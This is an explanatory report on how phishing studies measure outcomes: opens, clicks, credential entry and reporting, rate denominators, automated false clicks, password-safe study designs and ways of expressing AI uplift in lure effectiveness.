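# Outcome measures in phishing studies, from opens and clicks to credential entry, payment and reporting

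## What outcomes can a phishing study count?

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker poses as someone the recipient trusts and sends a message, usually an email, to obtain a password, a payment or something else of value. The message is called the lure. Some attackers send the same lure to thousands of people, while spear phishing tailors it to a particular recipient, using facts about that person's job or contacts. Companies, universities and researchers study how people respond by sending harmless imitations (simulated phishing) and recording what recipients do. They use the results to learn who is vulnerable, whether training works and, more recently, whether AI-written emails deceive more people than human-written ones.

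Every phishing study needs an outcome, which is an event to count for each recipient. The recipient may open the message, click, type a password, reply, pay, or alert the IT department. Some of these events are much closer to real harm than others, so a "success rate" means little unless readers know which event the researchers counted.

### Attacks with a link

In the familiar form of phishing, the email links to a landing page (the web page that opens after a click) that imitates a login form. The attack has to go through seven steps before it does damage.

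| Step | What happens | Does a simulation record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The lure leaves the sender's server | Yes |
| Delivered | The recipient's mail system accepts the message | Yes, through bounce notices |
| Opened | The recipient displays the message | Often, by indirect means |
| Clicked | The recipient follows the link to the landing page | Yes |
| Credentials submitted | The recipient enters a username and password and sends the form | Yes, if the landing page has a form |
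| Account accessed | The attacker logs in with the stolen password | No |
| Loss | The attacker takes money or data, or does other damage | No |

Commercial platforms log the first five steps automatically. Fortinet, a security company, says its platform counts emails sent and bounced, and recipients who opened the message, clicked, entered information on the landing page or reported the email. Gophish, another platform, shows a timeline of events for each recipient. These logs may not match what people did, because software can also open messages and follow links.

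The sequence changes only slightly for variants of the attack. In *Reports for Attack simulation training*, Microsoft's documentation for a simulator it sells with its email security products, scanning a QR code counts as a click because the code opens the same phishing address. When the lure carries a file, the recipient opens it and then enables its macros, small programs that can install malicious software. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month study of employees at a large company, grouped enabling macros and submitting credentials as "dangerous actions".

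A recipient makes several judgements between clicking a link and submitting a form, but a log shows only a single step. In *The Phishing Funnel Model*, Abbasi, Dobolyi and colleagues (2021) divide a person's interaction with a phishing website into four stages: visiting the site, browsing it, considering it legitimate and intending to transact with it. The last two are states of mind, so a server log cannot record them. The researchers tested the model on 49,373 phishing interactions by 1,278 employees of two organisations, and argue for modelling the stages together instead of one user action alone.

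### Attacks without a link

Many phishing messages contain nothing to click. An attacker who poses as a chief executive and asks an accountant to pay an invoice needs only a reply. The steps are then a reply, a conversation of one or more exchanges, and the requested action, such as a bank transfer or the release of a confidential document.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments that measured whether students complied with a request for information. Wright and Marett (2010), in *The Influence of Experiential and Dispositional Factors in Phishing*, gave 299 business students a secret code for a course website. They later emailed the students as a fictitious database administrator and asked for the code, and 32% replied with it. Vishwanath (2017), in *Getting Phished on Social Media*, sent 127 students a Facebook friend request and, two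 weeks later, a request for information. Accepting the friend request strongly predicted complying with the request for information.

How close a first response comes to causing harm therefore varies widely. In Wright and Marett's experiment, the reply itself contained the requested secret, whereas accepting Vishwanath's friend request gave the attacker little more than a way to keep talking. Payment requests are harder to simulate than either. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues tried simulating a fraudulent message from a chief executive, but cancelled it because it confused staff.

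### Reporting

The outcomes so far measure the attacker's progress. Reporting is a defensive action in which the recipient flags the message to the organisation as suspicious. It can happen at any point in either sequence, whether as soon as the recipient sees the lure or after they have typed a password and had second thoughts. Lain and colleagues' study used a reporting button with a checkbox for employees who had also visited the link or opened the attachment, so that the IT department would learn of a possible incident.

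A person can both click on a phishing email and report it, so Hydari and colleagues sort people into four groups: clicked and reported, clicked only, reported only, and neither. They use the term "safe handling" only for people who reported without clicking. The distinction matters when interpreting a low click rate, because someone who ignores a lure protects themselves but gives the organisation no warning.

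### Rates and what they divide by

An unconditional rate divides the count at some step by the number of messages at the start, whether sent or delivered. A conditional rate divides it by the count at an earlier step that recipients had to reach first, as in submissions per click. When one multiplies the conditional rates along the sequence, the intermediate counts cancel and the overall success rate remains:

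loss/sent = delivered/sent × opened/delivered × clicked/opened × submitted/clicked × accessed/submitted × loss/accessed

Lain and colleagues measured part of this chain. Their partner company sent 117,864 simulated phishes to 14,733 employees, who clicked on 6,680 of them, or 5.67%. In 4,885 cases, or 73.13% of clicks, the employees went on to a dangerous action. About 4.1% of all messages therefore ended in a dangerous action.

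One can also combine everything after the click into the conversion probability *q*, the probability that a click ends in a gain for the attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of those dangerous actions would have given a real attacker something of value. Then *q* would be 0.73 × 0.2, or about 0.15, and roughly 0.8% of the messages would have succeeded.

One group can click more often than another but submit credentials less often. Mt. SAC (2022), a community college in California, delivered 5,851 simulated phishing emails in a September campaign. Recipients clicked in 372 cases (6.4%) and supplied credentials in 164 (2.8% of emails delivered, or 44% of clicks). They clicked slightly more often than the company employees studied by Lain and colleagues, but took the harmful step less often. The comparison is loose because Lain and colleagues pooled eight different emails, counted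 macros as well as passwords, and put warnings on many of the messages.

The product rule holds only if every case counted at one step was also counted at the step before, so that nobody submits the form without having clicked, and if all the counts come from the same messages. A click rate also depends on whether it counts messages or people. Employees in Lain and colleagues' study clicked on 5.67% of messages, but 32.10% of employees clicked at least once, because each received eight messages.

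### A worked example from university logs

Hydari and colleagues analysed logs from a large research university that sent simulated phishing emails to its faculty and staff from June 2016 to February 2020. The data cover 17 campaigns and 19,341 employees. Each of the 192,840 observations is one email delivered to one employee. The average employee appears in about ten campaigns, so the researchers can also study repeat clicking.

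| Outcome | Rate | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 35.15% | Emails with a record of opening or not opening |
| Clicked | 12.47% | All 192,840 emails |
| Credentials submitted | 2.99% | Emails with a record of submitting or not submitting |
| Reported | 5.62% | All 192,840 emails |

Hydari and colleagues' submission rate of 2.99% covers fewer emails than their click rate of 12.47%. The platform tracked clicks and reports in every campaign but opens and submissions only in some, and the researchers calculated the open and submission rates from the observations that had a record. Dividing 2.99 by 12.47 therefore does not show that 24% of the people who clicked gave away their passwords.

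Calculating submissions per click requires the click rate in the campaigns that recorded submissions, which the published table does not give. With the published submission rate of 2.99%, about half of the clicks led to a submission if recipients in those campaigns clicked on 6% of the emails, but only about 15% did if they clicked on 20%. There is little reason to assume that those campaigns had an average click rate, since the lures ranged from order confirmations to threats of account deletion. Dividing 12.47 by 35.15 to get clicks per open has the same problem. Anyone who has the logs can avoid it by counting clicks only in the campaigns that also recorded the other outcome.

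The click and report rates at this university are percentages of the same simulated phishing emails, so they can be combined to show that between 81.9% and 87.5% of the emails were neither clicked nor reported. The lower figure applies if nobody both clicked and reported, and the higher if everyone who reported had also clicked.

### AI uplift as a ratio and as a difference

AI uplift in phishing is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. The term comes from the wider study of AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an uplift study as an evaluation of human performance on a task with and without AI assistance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that access to AI may improve performance, leave it unchanged or reduce it. In phishing, the performance is the attacker's, but researchers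 measure it through the recipients' responses. A typical experiment sends AI-written lures to one group and human-written lures to another. Researchers measure uplift by comparing the response rates in these two groups, or arms.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a ratio as the main measure, dividing the performance of humans with AI by the performance of humans alone. A value of 1.0 means no uplift, and 5.0 means a fivefold increase. An alternative is to subtract one rate from the other. If 2% of recipients submit credentials to human-written lures and 4% to AI-written ones, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 2 percentage points, or 20 extra submissions per thousand recipients. Rates of 20% and 40% also give a ratio of 2, but the difference is 20 points, or 200 extra submissions per thousand. The ratio is more useful for judging how much the attacker has improved, and the difference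 for estimating how many more people will submit credentials.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* describes the ratio's lack of units as a strength because it lets researchers compare studies with different performance metrics. In phishing studies, this can mislead readers because a doubling of clicks and a doubling of stolen passwords both appear as 2.0, although a click is a much earlier step in an attack.

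Lain and colleagues ran an experiment, unrelated to AI, that shows how the choice of outcome affects both the ratio and the difference between groups. They divided participants into three groups of nearly equal size, which saw no warning, a short warning or a detailed warning on top of the simulated phishes. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times and the group with short warnings 1,427 times, a ratio of 0.36. For dangerous actions, the counts were 2,994 and 998, a ratio of 0.33. The ratio was similar for both outcomes, but the difference was about a fifth smaller for dangerous actions (1,996) than for clicks (2,537). The ratio may not be as stable when the comparison is between human and AI authors.

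### Ease of recording and distance from harm

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit model of the risk. In phishing, the risk is compromise, meaning an attacker obtains access, money or data. Any earlier step in the attack is a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure because they cannot observe compromise itself.

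The outcomes that are easiest to record are the furthest from harm. Logging a click on a server takes almost no effort. Microsoft first offered records of reports, clicks and supplied credentials. It later added whether the recipient read, deleted, forwarded or replied to the message, but these measures are no closer to harm than the original ones. Organisations that run these exercises commonly use two figures, the click rate and the report rate. NIST (2023), the American standards institute, publishes a scale that helps interpret both by rating how hard a given email is to detect. To observe account access, a researcher would have to log in with somebody's stolen password, which raises ethical and legal problems that recording a click does not.

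The terms simulation platforms use can obscure the difference between entering credentials and having an account compromised. Microsoft defines an "actual compromise rate" as the number of users compromised by the simulation divided by the number who received it, and the dashboard at Mt. SAC accordingly lists 164 users as "compromised by entering credentials", although no attacker entered their accounts. Some of the 164 may have typed a false password, and a second login check could have kept an intruder out of other accounts. The much larger study by Lain and colleagues has the same uncertainty. Their partner company neither stored the passwords employees typed nor checked whether they were correct, so nobody knows how many of those passwords would have opened an account.

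## How far can recorded opens and clicks be trusted?

A web server logs both opens and clicks as requests. The log shows which address was requested and when, but not whether a person or a program made the request. Both counts can therefore be too high, and opens can also go unrecorded.

### Recording an open

An email can display images stored on a remote server. To track opens, the sender adds a tiny invisible image, called a tracking pixel, with a different address in each recipient's copy. When the recipient displays the message, the mail program requests the image, and the server uses the address to identify the recipient and logs an open. *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2025) analysed data collected this way from 96 simulated campaigns at 36 organisations, mostly in German-speaking countries. The campaigns delivered about 68,700 emails over 45 months.

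Open tracking misses anyone whose mail program does not load remote images. Some organisations block these images as a security measure, so an employee can read the whole message without the server recording an open.

False opens occur when an email's images load without anyone reading it. Braun and colleagues found that some protection tools might load the tracking pixel automatically and so inflate the open rate. Trend Micro, a security company, warns customers that a bot or a sandbox (an isolated environment for examining suspicious messages) may have interacted with an email before it reached the employee. Apple's Mail Privacy Protection, introduced in 2021, also downloads remote images in the background whether or not the user reads the message. Preview panes cause a milder version of the problem, because they can display a message and load its images while the recipient is only moving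 down the inbox.

Missing and false opens will not necessarily cancel out, because each depends on how an organisation has set up its email. Some of Braun and colleagues' results suggest that opens went unrecorded. Among campaigns with a password form, the emails they rated "very difficult" to detect had 3,441 deliveries, 260 opens and 222 clicks. About 85% of recorded openers therefore clicked, compared with 17% for "moderately difficult" emails. The researchers counted every clicker as an opener, so if blocked images hid other opens, most recorded openers would be clickers, as they are here. However, an unusually persuasive lure could produce the same pattern. Blocked images are also less likely because the company that ran the campaigns checked beforehand, with a technical contact at each organisation, that images loaded and opens registered, although this test may not have covered every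 employee's device.

Even an accurate open rate would be a poor guide to clicks. Braun and colleagues describe two emails, each sent to several organisations. One had an average open rate of 18% and a click rate of 9%, while the other had an open rate of 37% and a click rate of 4%.

### Recording a click

Click tracking gives each recipient a link with a slightly different web address. When a device requests that address, the server logs a click for that recipient and returns the landing page. The server also receives the device's IP address and usually a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser, its version and the operating system.

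Many email security products follow links to check whether they are dangerous. They may do this before the message reaches the inbox, and each visit looks like a click by the recipient. KnowBe4, a company that sells phishing simulations, lists several other causes of false clicks in its help page *Identify and Address False Positives*, including antivirus software, link previews on phones and the software that companies use to manage employees' mobile devices.

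When someone forwards a phishing message, the copy still contains the original recipient's link, so if a colleague clicks on it or a mail server scans it, the log shows a click by the original recipient. An employee who suspects the message may also submit the link to VirusTotal, a service that checks web addresses for threats, and the log can then record VirusTotal's visit as a click by that employee.

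SoSafe, another simulation company, found that software generated about 8% of all clicks on its platform on average, and well above 15% in some organisations with aggressive link scanning. At the average rate, a recorded click rate of 15% would fall to 13.8% after the automated clicks were removed. This is a vendor's estimate, published without its method, and the share varies widely between organisations. Those with lighter email security may have almost no automated clicks. At the other extreme, GoldPhish's *Why are clicks being recorded when users say they didn’t click anything?* tells customers that a click rate of 100% almost always points to scanners, and that this can happen even after an organisation has exempted some of the simulation's mail from scanning.

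### Separating software from people

The simplest test for bot activity is timing. KnowBe4 advises customers to suspect a bot when the delivery, open and click all occur within a minute of each other. This flags scanners that act on arrival, but it can also wrongly flag an employee who is looking at the inbox when the email arrives. It misses slower scanners, such as VirusTotal, whose analysis can take several hours.

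A network address that belongs to a security vendor is better evidence that a click was automated. Fegan's *PhishProof Click Filter*, the guide to another simulation product, describes how administrators can exclude such addresses and clean up the results of past campaigns. But an unfamiliar address alone proves little, because employees also click from home, over mobile networks and on public Wi-Fi.

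The browser's signature and behaviour can also help identify bots. KnowBe4 suggests looking for a browser or operating system that the organisation does not use, or an outdated version. Living Security's *How to Identify and Address False Positives on the Phishing Tool* describes how the company's platform marks a visit as bot activity if the visitor fails to load scripts that a real browser would normally run.

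SoSafe combines several of these signals with a hidden link. Scanners can find the link in each simulated email, but people cannot see it. When something follows the link, the system records the visitor's network address and flags every click from that address on the same email. It then scores each click using this flag and the click's timing and source, and removes any click whose score passes a threshold. The company says the current version reliably catches only clicks from Microsoft Defender Safe Links, a widely used scanner. The system could also remove real clicks if a scanner and an employee share a network address, as they might when the scanner runs on the employee's computer.

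A new filter can make behaviour appear to change. SoSafe began filtering on 4 March 2026 and did not change earlier data, so an organisation comparing its February and April campaigns might see the click rate fall even if employees behaved as before.

Braun and colleagues removed automated clicks by examining combinations of network address and user-agent string. The software making these clicks stood out because it followed the links in most of the delivered emails and had an older user-agent string than the employees' browsers. But they write that they can be sure a person clicked only if someone later submitted data on the landing page. This check was unavailable for 68 of their 96 campaigns because those had no form.

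Researchers can also estimate how many clicks are automated by sending the study's emails to mailboxes that nobody reads. Any click from such a mailbox must come from software, but the estimate holds only if these mailboxes have the same security settings as the participants' mailboxes.

### What false clicks do to a comparison

False clicks matter most when a study compares two groups. Suppose researchers send human-written lures to 1,000 people and AI-written lures to another 1,000. The table shows what the log would contain in three invented cases.

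| Case | Human-written arm | AI-written arm | True ratio | Recorded ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false clicks | 40 | 80 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 40 false clicks in each arm | 40 + 40 = 80 | 80 + 40 = 120 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 false clicks in one arm, 50 in the other | 40 + 10 = 50 | 40 + 50 = 90 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

In the second case, scanning adds the same number of false clicks, *f*, to each arm. If the two arms have *a* and *b* real clicks, the recorded ratio is (*a* + *f*)/(*b* + *f*), which gets closer to 1 as *f* grows. The difference between the arms remains 40 clicks.

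The difference between two arms also shrinks if the study counts people instead of clicks, because a false click changes nothing for someone who would have clicked anyway. If software follows the link in a share *s* of messages, regardless of what the recipient does, a true click rate *p* is recorded as *p* + *s*(1 − *p*), and the difference between the arms is multiplied by 1 − *s*. If *s* is 4% in the example, the study would count about 78 and 117 clickers, a difference of 38 or 39 instead of 40.

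The share of automated clicks in this invented example is much higher than SoSafe's average. If about 8% of all recorded clicks were automated and the false ones were spread evenly, each arm would have about five, and the recorded ratio would be 85/45, or 1.9. An average amount of scanning therefore reduces a large measured effect only slightly. The reduction is greater when real click rates are low, because the same number of false clicks makes up more of the total.

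The third case is more serious because scanning creates an apparent effect where none exists. This could happen if the arms contain employees of different organisations, or if researchers send the two sets of lures from different domains and a scanner rates one as riskier than the other. Randomly assigning people within the same organisation makes it likely that both arms have similar security settings, and using the same domain and server for both removes another source of imbalance. Neither step helps if the scanner reacts to the text of the message. For example, a scanner that follows links more often in crudely written messages will add more false clicks to the arm with the cruder lures. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many clicks they removed from each arm.

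### Clicks per message sent, delivered or opened

What a click rate measures depends on its denominator. Clicks per message sent reflect everything that happens between the attacker's server and the click, including any filtering. Clicks per message delivered exclude rejected messages, but some delivered messages may have landed in a spam folder. Clicks per message opened come closest to measuring how people respond to a message they have seen, but the denominator contains all the errors of open tracking.

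Braun and colleagues recorded 6,127 clicks, which is 8.9% of delivered emails but 30.5% of opened ones. The choice of base can also change which lure looks more effective. Among people who received the emails, 12.5% clicked when the lure was a limited deal or event, and 8.0% clicked when it was a vague file or work ticket. Among people who opened them, the order reversed, with 40% clicking on the deal or event and 55% on the file or ticket.

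The ratio between two click rates also depends on whether they are calculated per delivered email or per opened email. In the campaigns that had a password form, spear phishing drew clicks on 8.5% of delivered emails and generic phishing on 3.7%, a ratio of 2.3. Per opened email, the rates were 41% and 12%, a ratio of 3.5. The higher ratio could reflect better lures or more unrecorded opens in the spear-phishing campaigns.

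Even with perfect open tracking, using opened emails as the base for click rates would be a problem in an experiment. Random assignment makes the two arms comparable when the emails go out, but the sender's name and subject line influence who opens them. If one subject line attracts only trusting people and the other attracts almost everybody, the people who opened the two emails are no longer comparable. Messages sent or delivered is therefore a safer base for comparing the arms, with clicks per open added to help show at which stage they differ.

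The measured difference between spear phishing and generic phishing can also depend on whether every email or every campaign gets the same weight. Braun and colleagues report click rates calculated both ways from the same logs. When they pooled all emails, the click rate was 10.5% for spear phishing and 7.3% for generic phishing, a ratio of 1.4. When they averaged the rates of individual campaigns, so that a small campaign counted as much as a large one, the rates were 18.1% and 7.2%, a ratio of 2.5.

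### Exempting study mail from filters

Spam filters may stop a simulated phishing email because it resembles a real one, so organisations usually put the simulation's servers and domains on an allowlist, which exempts its mail from filtering. Fortra, a security company, recommends also exempting the mail from link scanners and running a test campaign to find any that still produce false clicks. An incomplete exemption can be the worst option for measurement, because the messages get through but scanners still follow the links.

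The exemption from filtering makes the results easier to interpret as a measure of human behaviour, but it also removes an obstacle that real attackers face. Suppose that recipients click on 9% of delivered emails, but that filters would stop 19 out of every 20 messages from a real attacker. The attacker would then get clicks on 0.45% of the messages sent. The 9% figure is the relevant one for judging how well employees recognise phishing, and the 0.45% figure for estimating an attacker's success.

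Using an allowlist to get a study's emails past spam filters can also distort a comparison between two kinds of lure. Suppose people click on 10% of the emails that reach their inbox, whether a human or an AI wrote them, but filters let through 10% of the human-written emails and 20% of the AI-written ones. An attacker would then get clicks on 1% of the human-written emails sent and 2% of the AI-written ones, so AI would have doubled the yield. A study with an allowlist would record the same click rate for both. It would also miss the opposite effect if filters caught more of the AI-written emails.

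### How much click rates vary

Verizon's annual report on data breaches, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), gives a median click rate of 1.4% across 8,395 simulated email campaigns. That is far below the rates in most of the studies described so far.

| Source | What the figure covers | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Median of 8,395 email campaigns | 1.4% |
| Lain and colleagues | All messages to employees of one company | 5.7% |
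| Mt. SAC | Delivered emails in one campaign at a college | 6.4% |
| Braun and colleagues | Delivered emails at 36 organisations | 8.9% |
| Hydari and colleagues | Delivered emails at one university | 12.5% |

Part of the gap may come from how the figures are calculated. A minority of campaigns with very high rates barely affects the median, which is the rate of the middle campaign, but raises a pooled average. In its 2021 edition, Verizon put the median at 3% and noted a long tail of companies with far higher rates. The fall to 1.4% may mean that employees have become more careful, but it may also reflect a different mix of companies supplying data, lures that are easier to spot, or better removal of automated clicks.

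The 2026 report also gives a median of about 2% for simulations that used text messages, voice calls and other phone-based methods. Verizon describes this as 40% higher than for email, but cautions that it had only 35 such campaigns.

In Braun and colleagues' data, click rates varied widely with the lure, from 3.3% for warnings about a compromised account to 12.5% for limited offers. Campaigns without a password form had a click rate of 10.1%, almost twice the 5.5% in campaigns with one. Recipients could not have seen the form before clicking, so its presence cannot explain the gap. Braun and colleagues suggest that the emails leading to a form were often alarming, which made people more cautious, while the others looked harmless.

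Click rates also differed by sector and department. Recipients clicked on 7% of emails in manufacturing and other industry, 8% in services such as hospitality and real estate, and 13% in knowledge-based services. The rates were 7% in finance and administration and 14% in sales and marketing, where employees often deal with strangers. The department figures are less certain because they come from only 14 organisations, with 714 emails to finance and administration and 562 to sales and marketing.

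These influences are hard to separate because the organisations did not all receive the same lures. One organisation received about 58% of all the "moderately difficult" emails, and a single campaign elsewhere supplied about 70% of the "very difficult" ones. This may be why the "moderately difficult" emails had the lowest click rate of all, below even the easiest to detect. Braun and colleagues report most of the differences as statistically significant, but their test treats each email as an independent trial. Employees of the same organisation share training, security software and often the same lure, so the 68,700 emails provide less information than the same number of independent trials would.

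Click rates within a single organisation can vary widely depending on the lure. Braun and colleagues cite a hospital study by Rizzoni and colleagues in which the click rate was 3% for one generic campaign and 55% for one customised email. Comparing a click rate for AI-written emails with a rate from another study is therefore of little use. Researchers need to send human-written emails to the same population at the same time for comparison.

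### What a click establishes

If a person made the recorded click, their device contacted a page under the sender's control, which in a real attack can be enough to cause harm. The page might exploit a browser flaw that the browser's makers have not yet discovered, or one for which the recipient's organisation has not installed the fix. Braun and colleagues also point out that the email addresses of people who click are worth more on the black market, which may lead to further attacks on them. They consider merely opening an email much less risky if the recipient's software is not significantly outdated.

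Most phishing pages need the visitor to do something after clicking. Many ask for a password, and in Braun and colleagues' campaigns with a form, 43% of the people who clicked went on to submit data. Other pages try to get the visitor to install malicious software. Verizon describes a technique called ClickFix, in which a page imitates a test for telling humans from bots but instructs the visitor to run a harmful command. It accounted for about 2.7% of the attacks that security tools detected at the browser.

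A click does not show that the person trusted the message. Someone may follow a link out of curiosity, or to inspect the page before reporting it, with no intention of typing a password.

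## How is password entry measured without collecting passwords?

Researchers can test whether people would give away a password, and they can do so without storing it. Storing it would put participants at risk, because anyone who obtained the study's records could log in to their accounts, including those on other sites where they reuse the password. Study designs differ in how much researchers learn about what a person typed and in who handles that input.

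| Design | What researchers learn | Risk that remains | What they miscount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page without a form | The recipient clicked | None to passwords | People who would have stopped at a form count as failures |
| Form that logs submission | The recipient sent the form | A faulty page could transmit or store the entry | Invented passwords count, but unsent ones do not |
| Form that also logs typing | The recipient began to fill in the form | A faulty page could transmit or store the entry | Invented passwords count, and so may entries abandoned after a few letters |
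| Check against the real login | The password was valid | The password passes through the researchers' page | Mistyped and outdated passwords do not count |
| Disguised link to the real site | The recipient logged in and replied | Very little, since researchers never handle the password | People who log in but do not reply do not count |

### Pages without a form

If the landing page has no form, a click is the last event a study can record. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month experiment of this kind with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Employees who clicked failed the test and saw either training material or, in a control group, an error message that did not mention phishing.

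Measuring clicks makes sense for lures that imitate attacks in which opening the page is enough to cause harm. But the hospital's lures also imitated password theft, which succeeds only if the recipient submits a password. Failure rates ranged from 1–2% for the dullest lures to about 30% for the most effective, and these figures don't show which lure would have collected the most passwords. A lure with a 30% click rate would collect passwords from 6% of recipients if 20% of clickers submitted one, while a lure with a 10% click rate would collect them from 8% if 80% of clickers did.

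### Counting submissions

A capture-free page has a form, but a script in the browser removes what the person typed before the form is sent, so the server records only which recipient submitted it. KnowBe4 describes ready-made pages that work this way in *Phishing for Sensitive Information Landing Pages*, and tells customers who build their own page to follow its instructions carefully so that the system does not log what people enter. The main risk is therefore a mistake in setting up the page, which an outsider can check for by examining what the browser sends.

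Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues ran an experiment with 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs without recording their passwords (*Informing, simulating experience, or both*, 2019). In the control group, about a third of employees clicked and 22% entered a password, or roughly two thirds of those who clicked. Other employees had received emails explaining phishing, which reduced clicks by 7 percentage points and password entries by 6. Relative to the control group, the emails prevented about a fifth of clicks and more than a quarter of password entries.

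Whether a submission shows that someone entered a password depends on the form. Some of the ministry's employees had received an earlier phishing email, which led to a form asking for a username, password and phone number. The page accepted the form even if they filled in only one field, so a count of submissions would include anyone who gave only a phone number. To exclude them, the page has to record which fields contained text, which it can do without sending the text itself.

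Invented passwords are harder to exclude. Someone who doubts a page may type nonsense to see how the page reacts or to waste the attacker's time, and a study that doesn't record passwords counts that person as a victim. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that their count of dangerous actions may be too high for this reason.

Invented passwords do not affect the ratio of submissions between two lures if they make up the same share for both. The shares may differ if one lure is cruder and more of the people who click on it are suspicious. Suppose two lures each draw 40 submissions, of which 12 are invented for the crude lure and 4 for the polished one. The logged totals are equal, but the polished lure has obtained 36 real passwords and the crude one 28.

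A page could detect some made-up entries without collecting them. Before discarding the entry, the script could check whether the username belongs to the recipient and whether the password meets the organisation's rules on length, and send back only a yes or no. This would exclude a few random letters but not a plausible fake.

### Recording what happens before submission

A page can also log that a person began to fill in the form. *The Effect of Repeated Login Prompts on Phishing Susceptibility* (Snyder, Kanich and Reiter, 2016) tested whether people who log in to websites more often become less careful. The 89 participants at a university in Chicago used a browser extension for two months, and half had to log in to popular sites more often than usual. They all then received a fake email about the $15 gift card they expected for taking part, with a link to an imitation of the university's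 login page.

The page logged each visit, how long it lasted, whether the visitor entered a username and password, and whether they submitted them. What they typed never left the browser. Of the 36 participants who visited the page, 35 submitted the form. In a survey immediately afterwards, 11 of the 35 said they had noticed that the page's address was not the usual one. Some of these 11 may have typed a false password, while others may have trusted the page despite the address.

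A person can lose a password without pressing the submit button. The web security company cside found a real phishing page that sent the contents of the password field as they changed. A study that counts only submissions would miss this loss. But someone who types three letters and stops has lost very little, so a page that logs typing should also record whether the person finished.

How a page detects input also affects the count. A script that listens for key presses will miss a pasted password. A script that checks whether a field has changed will detect the pasted password, but may also count a username that the browser filled in automatically.

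Password managers make it harder to tell why someone did not enter a password. These programs store each password with the address of the site it belongs to, and offer to fill it in when the user returns. An imitation page has a different address, so the manager offers nothing. Some users will take this as a warning and leave, while others will look up the password and copy it across. People who believe the page but do not know their password may give up, and the log will look the same as if they had spotted the deception.

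When a password manager keeps an employee from submitting a password, the log is accurate if the study measures harm, because an attacker would not have obtained the password. But it undercounts the people the lure convinced, and two groups of employees could have different submission rates only because one uses password managers more. Snyder and colleagues did not check whether participants had phishing protection in their browsers or other software.

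### Checking the password with the real login

An institution can rule out invented passwords by testing each one against its own login system. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues did this at Indiana University in *Social Phishing* (2005). They collected information about friendships from social networking sites and used it to send students emails that appeared to come from a friend. A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university email address. A link in the message led to a page outside the university's domain that asked for the student's university username and password.

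When a student submitted the form, the university's authentication service checked the password, and the researchers recorded the result without storing the password. They counted an attack as successful only if the student entered a valid username and password.

| Apparent sender | Students targeted | Valid logins | Success rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 487 | 349 | 72% (68–76%) |
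| A stranger at the university | 94 | 15 | 16% (9–23%) |

The ratio between the two rates is 4.5, and invented passwords cannot explain any of it. However, the control group was small, so the true ratio could plausibly be from about 3 to 7. The published version of *Social Phishing* (2007) describes the experiment as the first to provide a baseline success rate for individual phishing attacks.

Checking passwords can also undercount victims. A student who mistyped the password, or entered an old one, had fallen for the attack but did not count as a success unless they tried again. The check may also change behaviour, because a page that rejects a false password looks more genuine, and someone who was testing it may then enter the real one. A capture-free page that accepts any password would give the same person a reason to leave.

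Jagatic and colleagues wanted to see how many students would remain deceived after logging in successfully, so they showed them a false message saying the server was overloaded and to try again later. Some students returned and disclosed their passwords more than 80 times. A study that counts logins instead of people could therefore greatly exaggerate its success rate. Timing was less of a problem, since 70% of the successful logins occurred in the first 12 hours of the three-day experiment.

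This design exposes participants to more risk than a capture-free page because the password leaves their browser. A programming error could leave a copy in a server log, and participants have to trust the researchers that it did not. The researchers also need cooperation from whoever runs the login system and an ethics board's approval for the deception. Even a valid password may not open an account that has a second login check.

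### Sending people to the real site

Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz (2006) argue in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* that researchers should never have access to participants' credentials, so that they can prove afterwards that the study compromised nobody's account. They studied users of a popular online auction site, whose name they changed on legal advice. In *Real-World Phishing Experiments*, another account of the research, they use an eBay address as an example.

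The auction company was not collaborating with the researchers, so they could not ask it to check passwords. They relied instead on its messaging system. When one member asked another a question, the site emailed the question with a reply button, and the recipient had to log in to answer. The site then delivered the answer to the member who had asked, even if someone other than the original recipient had written it.

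The experiment used this feature in four steps:

1. The researchers sent a question from one account they controlled to another.
2. They forwarded the resulting email to a participant, altered to look as if the site had sent it to that person directly.
3. They replaced the link with one that looked untrustworthy but still led to the real site.
4. If the participant logged in and answered, the answer arrived in the first account.

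An answer proved that the participant had entered a valid password after following a suspicious link. The password went only to the auction site, which already had it.

About 11% of users answered when the link contained an unfamiliar domain name, and 7% when it contained a bare numerical address. With the site's ordinary link, 15% answered. This comparison is useful because many people ignore such questions even when they suspect nothing. The unfamiliar domain reduced answers by only about a quarter compared with the ordinary link, although the margins of error (3 and 4 percentage points) are too wide to be sure of the size of the effect.

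The response rate probably understates how many people would have given away their passwords, because it leaves out anyone who logged in but did not answer. The researchers also collected many of the email addresses automatically and could not be sure that each belonged to the right member, so some messages may have reached people who had no reason to respond. The design has little use elsewhere because few login systems give a researcher proof that somebody else has logged in.

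### From clicks to dangerous actions

Lain and colleagues measured what employees did after clicking in a much larger study. Their partner company chose the participants at random from a workforce of more than 56,000. It sent them the eight emails at random times between July 2019 and October 2020. Five linked to a phishing website and three carried an attachment. The company also varied the warnings and randomly decided which employees would see a training page after a dangerous action.

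About a quarter of the employees (3,747) submitted credentials or enabled macros at least once, and 896 did so more than once. One person fell for six of the eight emails.

The company could detect when an employee enabled macros in an attachment but not when someone merely opened and closed it. The researchers therefore set the number of clicks on attachments equal to the number of times employees enabled macros, so 100% of those clicks counted as leading to a dangerous action. Across all emails, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action, so the share for emails with links must have been lower if anyone enabled macros. For example, if three eighths of the 4,885 dangerous actions came from the three emails with attachments, removing them from the counts of actions and clicks would leave 3,053 submissions from 4,848 clicks, or 63%.

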